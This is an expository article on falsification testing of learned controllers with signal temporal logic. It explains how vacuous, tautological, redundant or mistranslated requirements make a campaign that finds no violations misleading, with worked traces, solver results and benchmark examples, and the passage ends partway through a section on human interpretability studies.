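# Specification adequacy and vacuous satisfaction in the falsification of learned controllers

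## Falsification, and what a campaign without violations takes for granted

Falsification is a method for testing control systems in simulation. An engineer writes a formal requirement, usually in a language called signal temporal logic, and a program searches for circumstances in which the simulated system violates it. The method developed around conventional controllers in cars, aircraft and industrial plants. Engineers now also apply it to learned controllers, whose mapping from measurements to actions comes from training, usually of a neural network.

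When a falsification search finds a violation, the engineer has a concrete failure to replay and study. When it finds none, the result is only as informative as the requirement. The formula may not express what its writer meant, the tests may never have produced the circumstances that the formula covers, or the engineers may have left out the requirement that mattered. Specification adequacy is the degree to which a controller that satisfies the written formulas, in tests that exercise them, behaves as people intended.

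A controller reads measurements from a physical system, which engineers call the plant, and issues a command. The plant's response becomes the next measurement, so the two form a closed loop. A test has to simulate both, because a small error in one command changes every measurement that follows. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021) collected nine such loops with conventional controllers and trained replacements for those controllers by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. In one of the nine, adaptive cruise control, the learned controller sets a car's acceleration to hold the driver's chosen speed while keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The lead car's acceleration is the outside influence on this loop.

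Simulation produces a trace, which Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) define in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* as the initial state together with the input and output signals, sampled at discrete times. For the cruise controller, a trace would hold the starting gap and speeds, the lead car's acceleration, and the gap and speed at every sample. Proof would be better than sampling traces, but it is rarely available. Verification is undecidable even for simple systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching (Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*).

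### The falsification loop

A falsification campaign searches, within a budget, for a trace that violates a formula. It needs a simulator, the formula and a way to score a trace against the formula. The score, called robustness, is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it. Its magnitude is larger the further the trace is from switching between satisfaction and violation.

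1. Choose an initial state and input signals within the permitted ranges.
2. Simulate the closed loop and record the trace.
3. Compute the robustness of the formula on that trace.
4. If the robustness is negative, stop and return the input as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise choose another input, usually one that past scores suggest will score lower, and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

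An input signal is a curve over time, but a search algorithm works on a finite list of numbers. The signal is therefore usually represented by a few control points, with the algorithm choosing the value at each and interpolation filling in the rest. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example on a simulated car with a conventional automatic transmission, whose speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Seven control points set the throttle and three set the brake, so each candidate is a list of ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, the robustness is about 0.42, and the search continues. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 at the 20th second, the robustness is −0.21, and the search stops.

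Tools differ mainly in how they choose the next input. Deshmukh and colleagues lay a grid over the input signals, change one value at a time and move to the neighbour with the lowest score. To avoid getting stuck in a local minimum, their program keeps a list of inputs it has already tried, occasionally accepts a worse neighbour, and jumps to a random input when progress stalls. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues have a large language model choose the next input, giving it the signal names as well as the scores. On six of 21 benchmark requirements, the model proposed a violating input on its first attempt in every run. One of the six was the speed limit of 120, for which uniform random sampling had found no violation in any of ten runs.

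The outcome "no violation found" therefore depends on which tool is searching. A yearly competition for falsification tools gives each tool ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run. One of its benchmarks is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which has internal memory. In the results published in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), no tool found a violation of the condenser's requirement. Yet in the previous year's results, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reproduce, the tool FReaK found one in all ten runs, after 45 simulations on average. The benchmark had not changed, but FReaK did not enter in 2026.

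Statistical estimates reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it. Part-X, an entry in the 2026 competition, estimates what share of the possible inputs violates a formula. Its 95% confidence interval for the condenser with freely shaped inputs was zero at both ends. It reported the same interval for a requirement on a line of five cars, even though nine of its ten runs had violated that requirement. A reported interval of zero therefore does not rule out violations in a very small part of the input space.

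### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about real-valued signals over time. According to Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Maler and Nickovic introduced it in 2004, and the robustness measure goes back to Donzé and Maler in 2010. A formula uses logical connectives to combine comparisons between a signal and a threshold, and temporal operators extend these over a window from a to b seconds after the present.

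In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of φ at time t.

| Formula | True at time t when | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| x > c | the signal x is above c at t | x(t) − c |
| x < c | the signal x is below c at t | c − x(t) |
| not φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both are true at t | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at t | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
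| φ implies ψ | φ is false or ψ is true at t | the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always(a, b) φ | φ is true at every time from t + a to t + b | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) over those times |
| eventually(a, b) φ | φ is true at some time from t + a to t + b | the largest ρ(φ, t′) over those times |

Published formulas usually use G or a square for "always" and F or a diamond for "eventually". Both derive from "until", another STL operator.

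The rules follow from reading robustness as a margin. The robustness of a conjunction is the minimum over its parts, because the part with the smallest margin is the easiest to violate, and "always" is a conjunction over time. The robustness of a disjunction is the maximum over its parts, because only one part needs to hold, and "eventually" is a disjunction over time. Implication needs no rule of its own, since "φ implies ψ" means "not φ, or ψ". To evaluate a formula, one applies the rules from the inside outwards and takes the value at time zero. If that value is exactly zero, the trace may or may not satisfy the formula.

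Many requirements are request-response formulas, which have the form "always, if this happens, then that follows within a given time". The condition is called the antecedent, and what must follow is the consequent. One example is the competition's benchmark for a neural network that positions a levitating magnet. At every moment from 1 to 37 seconds, if the magnet is off its reference position by more than a small tolerance, then a full second in which the error stays inside the tolerance must begin within 2 seconds.

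*Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) gives the required simulation length as the sum of the upper limits of the nested operators' time windows. For the magnet, this is 37 + 2 + 1 = 40 seconds, the simulation time that Khandait and colleagues list.

Real traces consist of samples, so "always" becomes the minimum over the sample times in the window, as in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017). The competition's benchmarks take a sample every 0.01 seconds. Coarser sampling can change a verdict. Khandait and colleagues could not confirm some violations that one tool had reported, because the tool had ignored the signals between its observation points.

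### A gap-keeping controller and three of its traces

Suppose that a learned controller, much like the cruise controller of Song and colleagues, drives a car behind another car. Its engineers test it against one formula: always in the first 20 seconds, if the gap is below 20 metres, the speed falls below 10 metres per second within 3 seconds. In STL:

always(0, 20) (gap < 20 implies eventually(0, 3) speed < 10)

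The antecedent is "gap < 20", with robustness 20 − gap. Implication reverses its sign, giving gap − 20. The consequent contributes the largest value of 10 − speed over the following 3 seconds, which is 10 minus the lowest speed in that time. At each moment the formula takes the larger of these two numbers, and the robustness of the whole trace is the smallest result over the first 20 seconds:

ρ = min over t from 0 to 20 of max( gap(t) − 20, 10 − lowest speed from t to t + 3 )

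A complete trace must last 20 + 3 = 23 seconds. The three traces below are invented and have one sample every 3 seconds, so that a reader can check them by hand. "Within 3 seconds" then means at this sample or the next, and the row for 21 seconds is included only to give the speed needed to check the row for 18 seconds.

In the first trace, the lead car slows from 25 to about 12 metres per second. The controller brakes late, then settles at the lead car's speed about 15 metres behind it.

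| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Gap − 20 | 10 − lowest speed in next 3 s | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 25 | 20 | −15 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 25 | 20 | −14 | 20 |
| 6 | 34 | 24 | 14 | −11 | 14 |
| 9 | 24 | 21 | 4 | −6 | 4 |
| 12 | 17 | 16 | −3 | −3 | **−3** |
| 15 | 15 | 13 | −5 | −2 | −2 |
| 18 | 15 | 12 | −5 | −2 | −2 |
| 21 | 16 | 12 | | | |

The smallest number in the last column is −3, so the trace violates the formula. At 12 seconds the gap is 17 metres, and 3 seconds later the car is still travelling at 13 metres per second. A campaign that reached this trace would stop and return the lead car's acceleration as the counterexample.

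In the second trace the lead car slows further, to about 7 metres per second, and the controller brakes in time.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Gap − 20 | 10 − lowest speed in next 3 s | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 25 | 20 | −15 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 25 | 20 | −12 | 20 |
| 6 | 32 | 22 | 12 | −5 | 12 |
| 9 | 22 | 15 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| 12 | 17 | 8 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 | 16 | 7 | −4 | 3 | 3 |
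| 18 | 16 | 7 | −4 | 3 | 3 |
| 21 | 17 | 7 | | | |

The robustness is 2. The gap is below 20 metres from the 12-second sample onwards, and the speed is below 10 soon enough each time. The condition arose, and the controller responded as the formula requires.

In the third trace the lead car hardly slows. The gap shrinks to 27 metres and then opens again, while the car keeps driving at 24 or 25 metres per second.

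| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Gap − 20 | 10 − lowest speed in next 3 s | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 25 | 20 | −15 | 20 |
| 3 | 38 | 25 | 18 | −15 | 18 |
| 6 | 35 | 25 | 15 | −15 | 15 |
| 9 | 31 | 25 | 11 | −14 | 11 |
| 12 | 28 | 24 | 8 | −14 | 8 |
| 15 | 27 | 24 | 7 | −14 | **7** |
| 18 | 29 | 24 | 9 | −14 | 9 |
| 21 | 32 | 24 | | | |

The robustness is 7, the best score of the three. Every number in the last column comes from the gap, not the speed. The antecedent never became true, so the trace contains no information about whether the controller brakes when it should, and a car with failed brakes could have produced the same trace.

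### Five premises behind "no violation found"

A reported violation is easy to check. The competition's organisers re-run the submitted inputs and confirm that the formula fails. Even a badly written formula tends to come to light this way, because an engineer who studies the counterexample will notice if the car did nothing wrong. A campaign without violations gives nobody a particular trace to look at. To get from "no violation found" to "the controller behaves as intended", a person has to accept five premises:

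1. The formula expresses what its writer meant.
2. The formulas together cover everything that matters.
3. The passing traces put the formulas to the test.
4. The search would have found a violation had there been one.
5. The simulator and its inputs represent the world in which the controller will operate.

The first three requirements, which are the subject here, concern the specification. The last two concern the strength of the search and the fidelity of the simulation. The evidence must meet each requirement separately. A better search algorithm helps with the fourth but not with the first two. It may help with the third if the extra simulations happen to bring the cars close together.

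The speed-limit example shows that a formula can fail to express what its writer meant. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe a near miss in which the car stays below 120 for 20 seconds, satisfying the formula, and exceeds 120 shortly afterwards. This result is right if the engineers wanted to know how fast the car can accelerate. But if they wanted a general speed limit and chose 20 seconds for convenience, the trace passes only because the window ends too soon, and more searching within the window will not correct that.

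A specification can leave out important behaviour even when each of its formulas is correct. The condenser's requirement is that the pressure stay between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second of a 35-second simulation, with no limit during the first 30 seconds. That may be reasonable for testing whether the pressure settles, but a campaign that finds no violation does not show how the pressure behaves before then. Similarly, the gap-keeping formula has no condition against collisions, so a car that slowed to 9 metres per second and then hit a stationary vehicle would satisfy it.

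The premise about passing traces does not hold for the third trace above. This is usually called vacuous satisfaction, where a trace satisfies a formula without testing some part of it, typically the consequent. The condenser's requirement has no antecedent, so every simulation tests it. Whether a simulation tests a request-response formula depends on the inputs. If the permitted accelerations of the lead car were so mild that the gap never fell below 20 metres, all 1,500 simulations of a campaign could resemble the third trace. The lowest robustness in the log might then be 7, which looks safer than the 2 that the controller achieved by braking.

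## Formulas that are always true or contain parts that never matter

Some formulas hold for every possible signal, and others contain a comparison that never affects the result. An engineer can check for these defects without a controller, a plant or a search budget, because which signals satisfy a formula depends only on the formula.

### A requirement that no car can violate

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe an online survey in which people with a working knowledge of temporal logic translated English requirements into formulas. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds the vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic answered:

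eventually(0, 30) (speed > 100 implies always(0, 20) speed > 100)

This is a tautology, which means that every signal satisfies it. Two cases cover all the possibilities:

- The speed is 100 or less at some time in the first 30 seconds. The antecedent is false at that time, so the implication is true, and "eventually" needs only one such time.
- The speed is above 100 throughout the first 30 seconds. At time zero, then, the speed stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds. The consequent is true at time zero, and so is the implication.

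The robustness of this formula is the largest value, over the first 30 seconds, of either 100 − speed or (the lowest speed in the following 20 seconds) − 100. A car that starts from rest scores at least 100, because 100 − speed is 100 at time zero. It scores 100 whether it stays parked or accelerates to 120 and holds that speed. A falsification campaign would use all its simulations without finding a violation, and every simulation would show a comfortable margin.

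The respondent needed "and" where the formula has "implies":

eventually(0, 30) (speed > 100 and always(0, 20) speed > 100)

The comparison before "and" is redundant because the window of "always" starts at the current time, so the formula can be shortened to eventually(0, 30) always(0, 20) speed > 100. A parked car now scores −100.

Better tools do not necessarily prevent the mistake. *ViSpec* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015) presents a graphical program in which users build formulas from templates. One template is "eventually always", the pattern this requirement needs, and the program helps users fill in the time limits by completing an English sentence. Even so, one person using it for the same requirement produced exactly the tautology above. Dokhanchi and colleagues call their survey results preliminary, so these two answers show that the mistake happens but not how often.

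### Validity, redundancy and inherent vacuity

A formula is satisfiable if at least one signal makes it true. Dokhanchi and colleagues use "validity" for the check that a formula is satisfiable and not a tautology, whereas logicians call a formula valid if it is always true. An unsatisfiable formula shows up in the first simulation because every signal violates it, but no signal violates a tautology, so the campaign looks like a success.

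Redundancy concerns formulas joined by "and". A conjunct is redundant if the other conjuncts already imply it. Another ViSpec user translated the same speed requirement as:

eventually(0, 30) speed > 100 and eventually(0, 20) speed > 100

A car that exceeds 100 within 20 seconds has also done so within 30, so the conjunct with the 30-second limit is redundant. Redundancy can be harmless, since engineers often add requirements one at a time and may repeat themselves. Here, however, it results from mistakenly writing the 20 seconds for which the car should hold its speed as a second deadline, so the formula never requires the car to stay above 100.

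Inherent vacuity concerns parts of a formula that make no difference whatever the system does. The definition uses literals, which are single comparisons, such as speed > 100, or their negations. If replacing one occurrence of a literal by "false" leaves an equivalent formula, the original is inherently vacuous. Dokhanchi and colleagues give this example:

eventually(0, 10) (speed > 100 or eventually(0, 10) speed > 80)

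Any speed above 100 is also above 80, so replacing speed > 100 with "false" in the formula "speed > 100 or speed > 80" never changes whether the formula is true.

Before a literal is replaced with false, each implication must become a disjunction, and every negation must move inwards until it applies to a single comparison. In a formula of this shape, the replacement can make the formula harder to satisfy but never easier. The altered copy therefore always implies the original, and the only remaining check is whether the original implies the altered copy.

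A request-response formula usually passes this test. In always(0, 5) (request implies eventually(0, 10) acknowledgement), the request and the acknowledgement each affect whether the formula holds for some signals. However, a trace without a request still satisfies the formula vacuously.

### Three checks with one kind of question

A program that decides satisfiability can check for all three defects, because one formula implies another for every signal exactly when no signal satisfies both the first formula and the negation of the second.

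| Check | What the solver receives | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | the formula, and separately its negation | either one is unsatisfiable |
| Redundancy | all the other conjuncts, and the negation of the conjunct under test | the combination is unsatisfiable |
| Inherent vacuity | the whole specification, and the negation of a copy with one literal replaced by "false" | the combination is unsatisfiable |

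The survey answer fails at the validity check. Its negation is:

always(0, 30) (speed > 100 and eventually(0, 20) speed ≤ 100)

At time zero, this requires the speed to drop to 100 or less within 20 seconds, while "always" requires it to stay above 100 for 30 seconds, so no signal can satisfy both.

Dokhanchi and colleagues used a solver for metric interval temporal logic, which has the same "always" and "eventually" operators but uses true-or-false variables instead of comparisons between signals and numbers. Translating a formula into this logic can lose information. If speed > 100 becomes a and speed > 80 becomes b, the solver treats a and b as unrelated. It then allows cases where the speed is above 100 but not above 80, which makes the vacuous example above appear sound.

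Their program avoids this by splitting overlapping comparisons before it translates them:

1. Look for two comparisons that can be true at the same time, such as speed > 100 and speed > 80.
2. Replace them with up to three that cannot: the values that satisfy both, those that satisfy only the first, and those that satisfy only the second. Here this leaves a for speed > 100 and c for speeds above 80 and up to 100.
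3. Repeat until no two comparisons overlap.
4. Rewrite the original comparisons in terms of the new ones, so that speed > 80 becomes "a or c".

The vacuous example becomes eventually(0, 10) (a or eventually(0, 10) (a or c)), and the solver can now detect that the first a is redundant. The number of new comparisons can grow exponentially with the number of original ones, but this is acceptable because requirements usually contain few comparisons.

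The program checks a formula for validity, then redundancy, then inherent vacuity. It stops at the first check the formula fails and returns the formula to its writer with an explanation, such as the redundant conjunct or a shorter equivalent formula.

### Results on 87 user-written formulas

The formulas for the experiment came from the usability study of ViSpec. Twenty participants were from the academic community at Arizona State University, mostly with engineering backgrounds, and reported little or no experience with requirements. Ten came from industry in the Phoenix area and had worked with system requirements, though not necessarily in formal logic. Each participant received ten English requirements for a car and built formulas for them in ViSpec.

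| Check | Formulas tested | Formulas that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 87 | 5 |
| Redundancy | 82 | 9 |
| Inherent vacuity | 73 | 5 |

The program flagged 19 of the 87 formulas, or about 22%, and the other 68 passed. That figure is not an error rate for the study, because thirty people with ten tasks each could have produced up to 300 formulas. It also does not show how many formulas had more than one defect, because the program stopped checking a formula at its first failure. The redundancy check covered only top-level conjunctions, so it would have missed a redundant part deeper in a formula.

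The flagged formulas that Dokhanchi and colleagues print are mostly wrong in ways that matter. One task asked that, at every moment in the first 40 seconds, the speed go over 100 within the next 10 seconds. A participant wrote:

always(0, 40) speed > 100 and always(0, 40) eventually(0, 10) speed > 100

The second conjunct is correct, but the check reported it as redundant because the first is much stronger. The requirement allows a car to rise above 100 and fall back repeatedly, but the formula does not. Deleting the redundant conjunct would leave only the incorrect one, so the report is useful here as a reason to reread the formula rather than shorten it.

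The hardest formula to check came from a task with nested conditions. If the speed goes over 80 and the engine speed then goes over 4000 within 20 seconds, the car must stay above 100 for 30 seconds. One participant wrote:

eventually(0, 40) ((speed > 80 implies eventually(0, 20) engine speed > 4000) and always(0, 30) speed > 100)

The last part already requires the speed to exceed 100 at that moment, so the condition "speed > 80" is always true there and has no effect. The formula is therefore inherently vacuous. It also requires every car to exceed 100, even though the task called for this only under certain conditions.

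The check took 39,645 seconds, about 11 hours, to reach that verdict on a processor from the early 2010s. For two of the formula's four literals, the solver needed more than 19,500 seconds each to establish that no signal existed. Stopping after the first of these would have halved the time. One other formula took 17,421 seconds at the vacuity stage, while the tautology took 7 seconds and the oscillation example took 29. The check runs once per formula, not once per simulation, so an engineer could leave it running overnight.

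Dokhanchi and colleagues also found a shortcut for checking the satisfiability of formulas whose only temporal operator is "always". Removing the time limits makes such a formula stricter, so any signal that satisfies the untimed version also satisfies the timed one. The untimed version belongs to linear temporal logic, for which solvers are much faster. On eight examples, the shortcut was 36 to 333 times as fast. It is inconclusive when the untimed version is unsatisfiable, and it does not apply to formulas that mix "always" with "eventually", such as the 11-hour one.

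### Solvers that work on STL directly

The translation has since become unnecessary for many formulas. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (Melani, Bartocci and Chiari, 2025) decides satisfiability by building a tree. Each node lists what must hold at one moment. A disjunction splits the node into branches, and a branch closes when its comparisons contradict each other, as speed > 100 and speed < 80 do. If every branch closes, the formula is unsatisfiable. An arithmetic solver checks for contradictions using the actual numbers, so the method doesn't need to split overlapping comparisons first. It assumes discrete time steps and bounded time windows.

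Their program checked 31 requirements from an aerospace company in 4.9 seconds. It needed 1.9 seconds for 37 requirements on the orientation of a satellite, on which an older method had not finished after 120 seconds. It also found that three sets of requirements adapted from earlier publications were inconsistent, meaning that no signal could satisfy all the formulas in the set. One of them, for a railroad system, contains these two formulas about an angle:

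always(3, 50) eventually(5, 20) angle ≥ 80

always(10, 60) (angle ≥ 80 implies always(20, 40) angle < 60)

The first formula requires the angle to reach 80 at some time s between 10 and 25. The second formula then requires the angle to stay below 60 from s + 20 to s + 40. But the first also requires it to reach 80 again between s + 20 and s + 35, so no controller can satisfy both. A campaign that tested the formulas separately would find a violation of at least one of them for any controller, and the engineers might try to repair a controller that was not at fault. Some of the conflicts may have arisen when Melani and colleagues adapted the requirements, so the three sets are weak evidence about how often engineers write contradictory requirements.

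The solver itself had a defect. Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues (2026), in *STLSat*, a team that includes two of its developers, showed that it could return wrong answers. To save time it skipped moments at which nothing seemed to change, and in some nested formulas it skipped a moment that mattered. Their example is:

always(0, 5) (x ≥ 0 or always(2, 2) x ≥ 0) and always(3, 5) x < 0

At time 3, x is negative, so the first conjunct requires x ≥ 0 two steps later, at time 5. The second conjunct requires x < 0 at time 5, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The older program jumped from time 3 to time 5 and wrongly moved the obligation to time 7, when x could be positive again, so it reported the formula as satisfiable.

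The three checks report a defect when a combination of formulas is unsatisfiable, so a solver that wrongly answers "satisfiable" will miss a tautology or a redundant conjunct. Zamponi and colleagues corrected the rule for skipping and gave a computer-checkable proof that the new rule is correct. On the nine published sets of requirements, the old program and every new method that finished gave the same verdicts, so the flaw did not affect the three inconsistencies.

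The new program, STLSat, runs three methods in parallel because none is best on every formula. For the satellite requirements, one method finished in 0.02 seconds and the others did not finish within 120 seconds. For the aerospace requirements, only a different method succeeded, taking 37.6 seconds. STLSat can construct an example signal for a satisfiable formula and list conflicting requirements from an inconsistent set. Given three requirements for an irrigation system, it listed the two that conflicted and left out the third, an upper limit on the flow. The lists it returns are not always the shortest possible.

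These solvers make it practical to check a whole set of requirements before each campaign, but the published timings do not show how much faster the vacuity check would be. Melani and colleagues suggest replacing the solver that Dokhanchi and colleagues used with their own, but they did not run the redundancy and vacuity checks. In the worst case, the memory needed to decide satisfiability can still grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

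Fast checks are also useful when a language model writes the formulas. In *LTLGuard* (2026), small language models translated three contradictory English requirements into linear temporal logic: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. A correct translation is therefore unsatisfiable. With some wordings, one version of the system translated each requirement correctly but joined the results with "or" instead of "and". Someone who knew that the requirements conflicted could spot the mistake because the solver reported no conflict.

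### A wrong formula that passes all three checks

Dokhanchi and colleagues state that their checks find some logical problems but not all of them. Their own paper contains an example. Among the requirements for a simulated automatic transmission is that within 10 seconds the speed exceeds 80 and from then on the engine speed stays below 4500. The formula next to it is:

eventually(0, 10) (speed ≥ 80 implies always(0, 30) engine speed ≤ 4500)

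This is the same mistake as in the survey answer, with "implies" where the requirement has "and". But the comparisons now concern two different quantities, so the formula is not a tautology. A signal violates it if the speed is at least 80 for the first 10 seconds and the engine speed exceeds 4500 at 10 seconds. The formula has no redundant conjunct because it contains no conjunction. It is not inherently vacuous either, because replacing either comparison with "false" changes which signals satisfy it. The formula therefore passes every check, even though a parked car satisfies it.

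The checks compare a formula with its negation, with altered copies of itself and with other formulas, but not with the English requirement, so they cannot distinguish a logically sound formula with the wrong meaning from a correct one. The solver also considers every mathematically possible signal, including signals that no car could produce. This formula can fail only if the speed is at least 80 from time zero, so it can never fail for a car that starts from rest, and a campaign would be as uninformative as one run against the tautology. Finding the error takes a person who knows the requirement and can tell that the formula means something else, an ability that researchers have tested in experiments.

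## Formulas that say something other than what was meant

The transmission formula that passes all three checks goes back to a correct one. Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos (2015), in *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems*, proposed a simulated car with an automatic transmission as a test case for verification tools. They listed eight requirements, each in English and in temporal logic. The seventh is that within T seconds the speed is above a threshold v, and from that point on the engine speed stays below a threshold w:

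eventually(0, T) (speed ≥ v and always engine speed < w)

Dokhanchi and colleagues give almost the same English sentence, with a deadline of 10 seconds and thresholds of 80 and 4500. Their formula has "implies" where the original has "and". Hoxha and Fainekos worked on both papers, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

In the benchmark, the car starts at rest, so no drive can violate the faulty formula, and every drive scores at least 80. Replacing "implies" with "and" gives a car that stays parked a score of −80.

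Even the correct formula can be violated when the gearbox works correctly. The throttle may take any value from 0 to 100, so a driver who barely presses it will not reach 80 within 10 seconds, and a campaign would return that drive as a violation. The requirement becomes informative only if the engineer restricts the inputs to hard acceleration.

The opposite mistake, "and" where the requirement has a condition, also occurs. One ViSpec user, given the task with nested conditions on speed and engine speed, wrote:

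eventually(0, 40) speed > 80 and eventually(0, 40) engine speed > 4000 and eventually(0, 40) always(0, 30) speed > 100

The formula now requires both conditions to occur and no longer specifies their order. A car that never exceeds 50 complies with the English but violates the formula. An ordinary slow drive exposes this mistake in the first few simulations, so it is less dangerous than writing "implies" where "and" was meant. That mistake makes the formula easier to satisfy, and the campaign then ends without a violation.

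### Nesting, time windows and thresholds

"Eventually always" and "always eventually" look alike and mean different things. A second benchmark from Hoxha and colleagues is a fuel controller that must keep the ratio of air to fuel within bounds. Whenever the ratio leaves them, it must return within 1 second and stay inside for a second:

always (ratio out of bounds implies eventually(0, 1) always(0, 1) ratio within bounds)

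If the ratio crosses the bounds every half second, it never stays inside them for a full second, so the trace violates the formula. If the two inner operators are swapped, the same trace passes, because the ratio is never outside the bounds for more than half a second. The swapped formula therefore accepts a controller that keeps overshooting its target, which the requirement was supposed to exclude.

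A time window can go wrong by a single instant. Another transmission requirement forbids shifting from second gear to first and back to second in less than 2.5 seconds. In the original, the window for "not in second gear" begins just after the current moment. Dokhanchi and colleagues print a window that includes it:

always(0, 27.5) ((gear is 2 and eventually(0, 0.04) gear is 1) implies always(0, 2.5) gear is not 2)

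When the antecedent holds, the car is in second gear, but the consequent requires that it not be in second gear at that moment. As printed, the formula therefore forbids every shift from second to first in that period, however long the car then stays in first. Their requirement about shifts into first gear has the same fault. Both formulas are too strict, so a campaign would produce false alarms. The inherent vacuity check would also flag them, because replacing the consequent with "false" leaves an equivalent formula, but Dokhanchi and colleagues report that check only for the formulas from the usability study.

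No logical check can find a wrong unit. In the gap-keeping formula, the speed must fall below 10 metres per second, which is 36 kilometres per hour. Suppose the engineer writes "speed < 36" while the simulator records metres per second. The first of the three invented traces, in which the controller brakes too late, now passes by a wide margin, scoring 15 instead of −3. The lowest result comes at 6 seconds, when the lowest speed in the next 3 seconds is 21 metres per second, and 36 − 21 = 15.

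A small error in a threshold can also matter a lot, as the competition's levitating magnet shows. The formula allows a position error of 0.005 plus 0.03 times the reference position. Khandait and colleagues also report results with 0.04 in place of 0.03, which raises the tolerance at a reference of 2 from 0.065 to 0.085. With the same controller and freely shaped inputs, uniform random sampling found violations of the tighter version in all ten runs, after 39 simulations on average, but none of the looser version. ForeSee, a tool that searches the parts of a formula separately, still found violations of the looser version in nine runs out of ten, after 326 simulations on average. The right tolerance depends on what the magnet is for, so no search can determine it.

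### Formulas that look past the end of the simulation

The formula with the misplaced "implies" has a second defect. Its windows of 10 and 30 seconds add up to 40 seconds, but Dokhanchi and colleagues simulate for only 30. Under their definitions, a window ends where the trace ends, so "always" checks only the part of the window that the simulation covers. If the simulation covers none of it, "always" counts as true and "eventually" counts as false. If the speed first reaches 80 at 10 seconds, the formula checks the engine speed for 20 seconds instead of the intended 30.

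A smaller mismatch appears in the competition's benchmark for an engine's fuel control. After any sharp throttle change between 11 and 50 seconds, an error signal for the air-fuel ratio must stay below 0.008 from 1 to 5 seconds later. Checking this in full requires 55 seconds of simulation, but Khandait and colleagues list a minimum of 51. The difference is harmless for the competition's inputs if the throttle's ten segments over 50 seconds are equally long, because the last change then comes at 45 seconds and the last check ends at 50. But if an engineer reused the formula with a throttle change at 49 seconds, a 51-second simulation would cover only 1 of the 4 seconds in which the error must stay small.

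### What the competition's reports record

The two most recent competition reports record no corrections to the formulas, although the competition has used these benchmarks for years. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists the changes since 2024 as the loss of three tools, five new synthetic models and updated validation scripts. The 2026 report states that the benchmark did not change, and the tables of formulas in the two reports match.

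The reports record that the transmission requirements are specific versions of the ones Hoxha and colleagues proposed, and some of the differences are substantial. The original requirement that the engine speed never reaches a threshold has become a limit of 4750 for the first 10 seconds. The brake input runs from 0 to 325 in the competition and from 0 to 100 in the original, although Hoxha and colleagues note that the range depends on the load one wants to model. The gear requirements use "next", which in the original means the next sample. The competition defines it as "at some time between 0.001 and 0.1 seconds later" and also places it in front of the consequent. The 2.5 seconds therefore begin after the shift, which avoids the contradiction in the version that Dokhanchi and colleagues print. The competition's list omits the seventh requirement, which has the misplaced "implies".

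Since 2021 the organisers have also checked the submitted violations independently. According to the *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (2021), these checks uncovered configuration errors and discrepancies in computation. In 2026 the validator rejected some fuel-control inputs because the throttle was exactly 61.2, and the rules require a lower value. The tool had kept the throttle below 61.2, but the export format had rounded the number up. Such validation catches errors in running a test, but it evaluates the same formula again, so it would confirm a false alarm caused by a formula that is too strict.

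### How well people judge formulas

Papers on temporal logic often recommend it because people can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claim it is interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors. They then ran their own test.

Their 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that specifies and verifies systems mathematically. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never moved. Each case showed a starting position and an STL specification for the blue team's plans, and the participant had to choose one of three answers:

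- The specification is valid, which means that every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

Each participant first read the rules and an explanation of STL and practised with feedback. Then each judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and rated their confidence in every answer. They earned 5 dollars plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorer earned a further 25 dollars. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols. Participants saw them as raw formulas, as indented English text, and as decision trees.

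The mean score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give about 33%. However, half the cases were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

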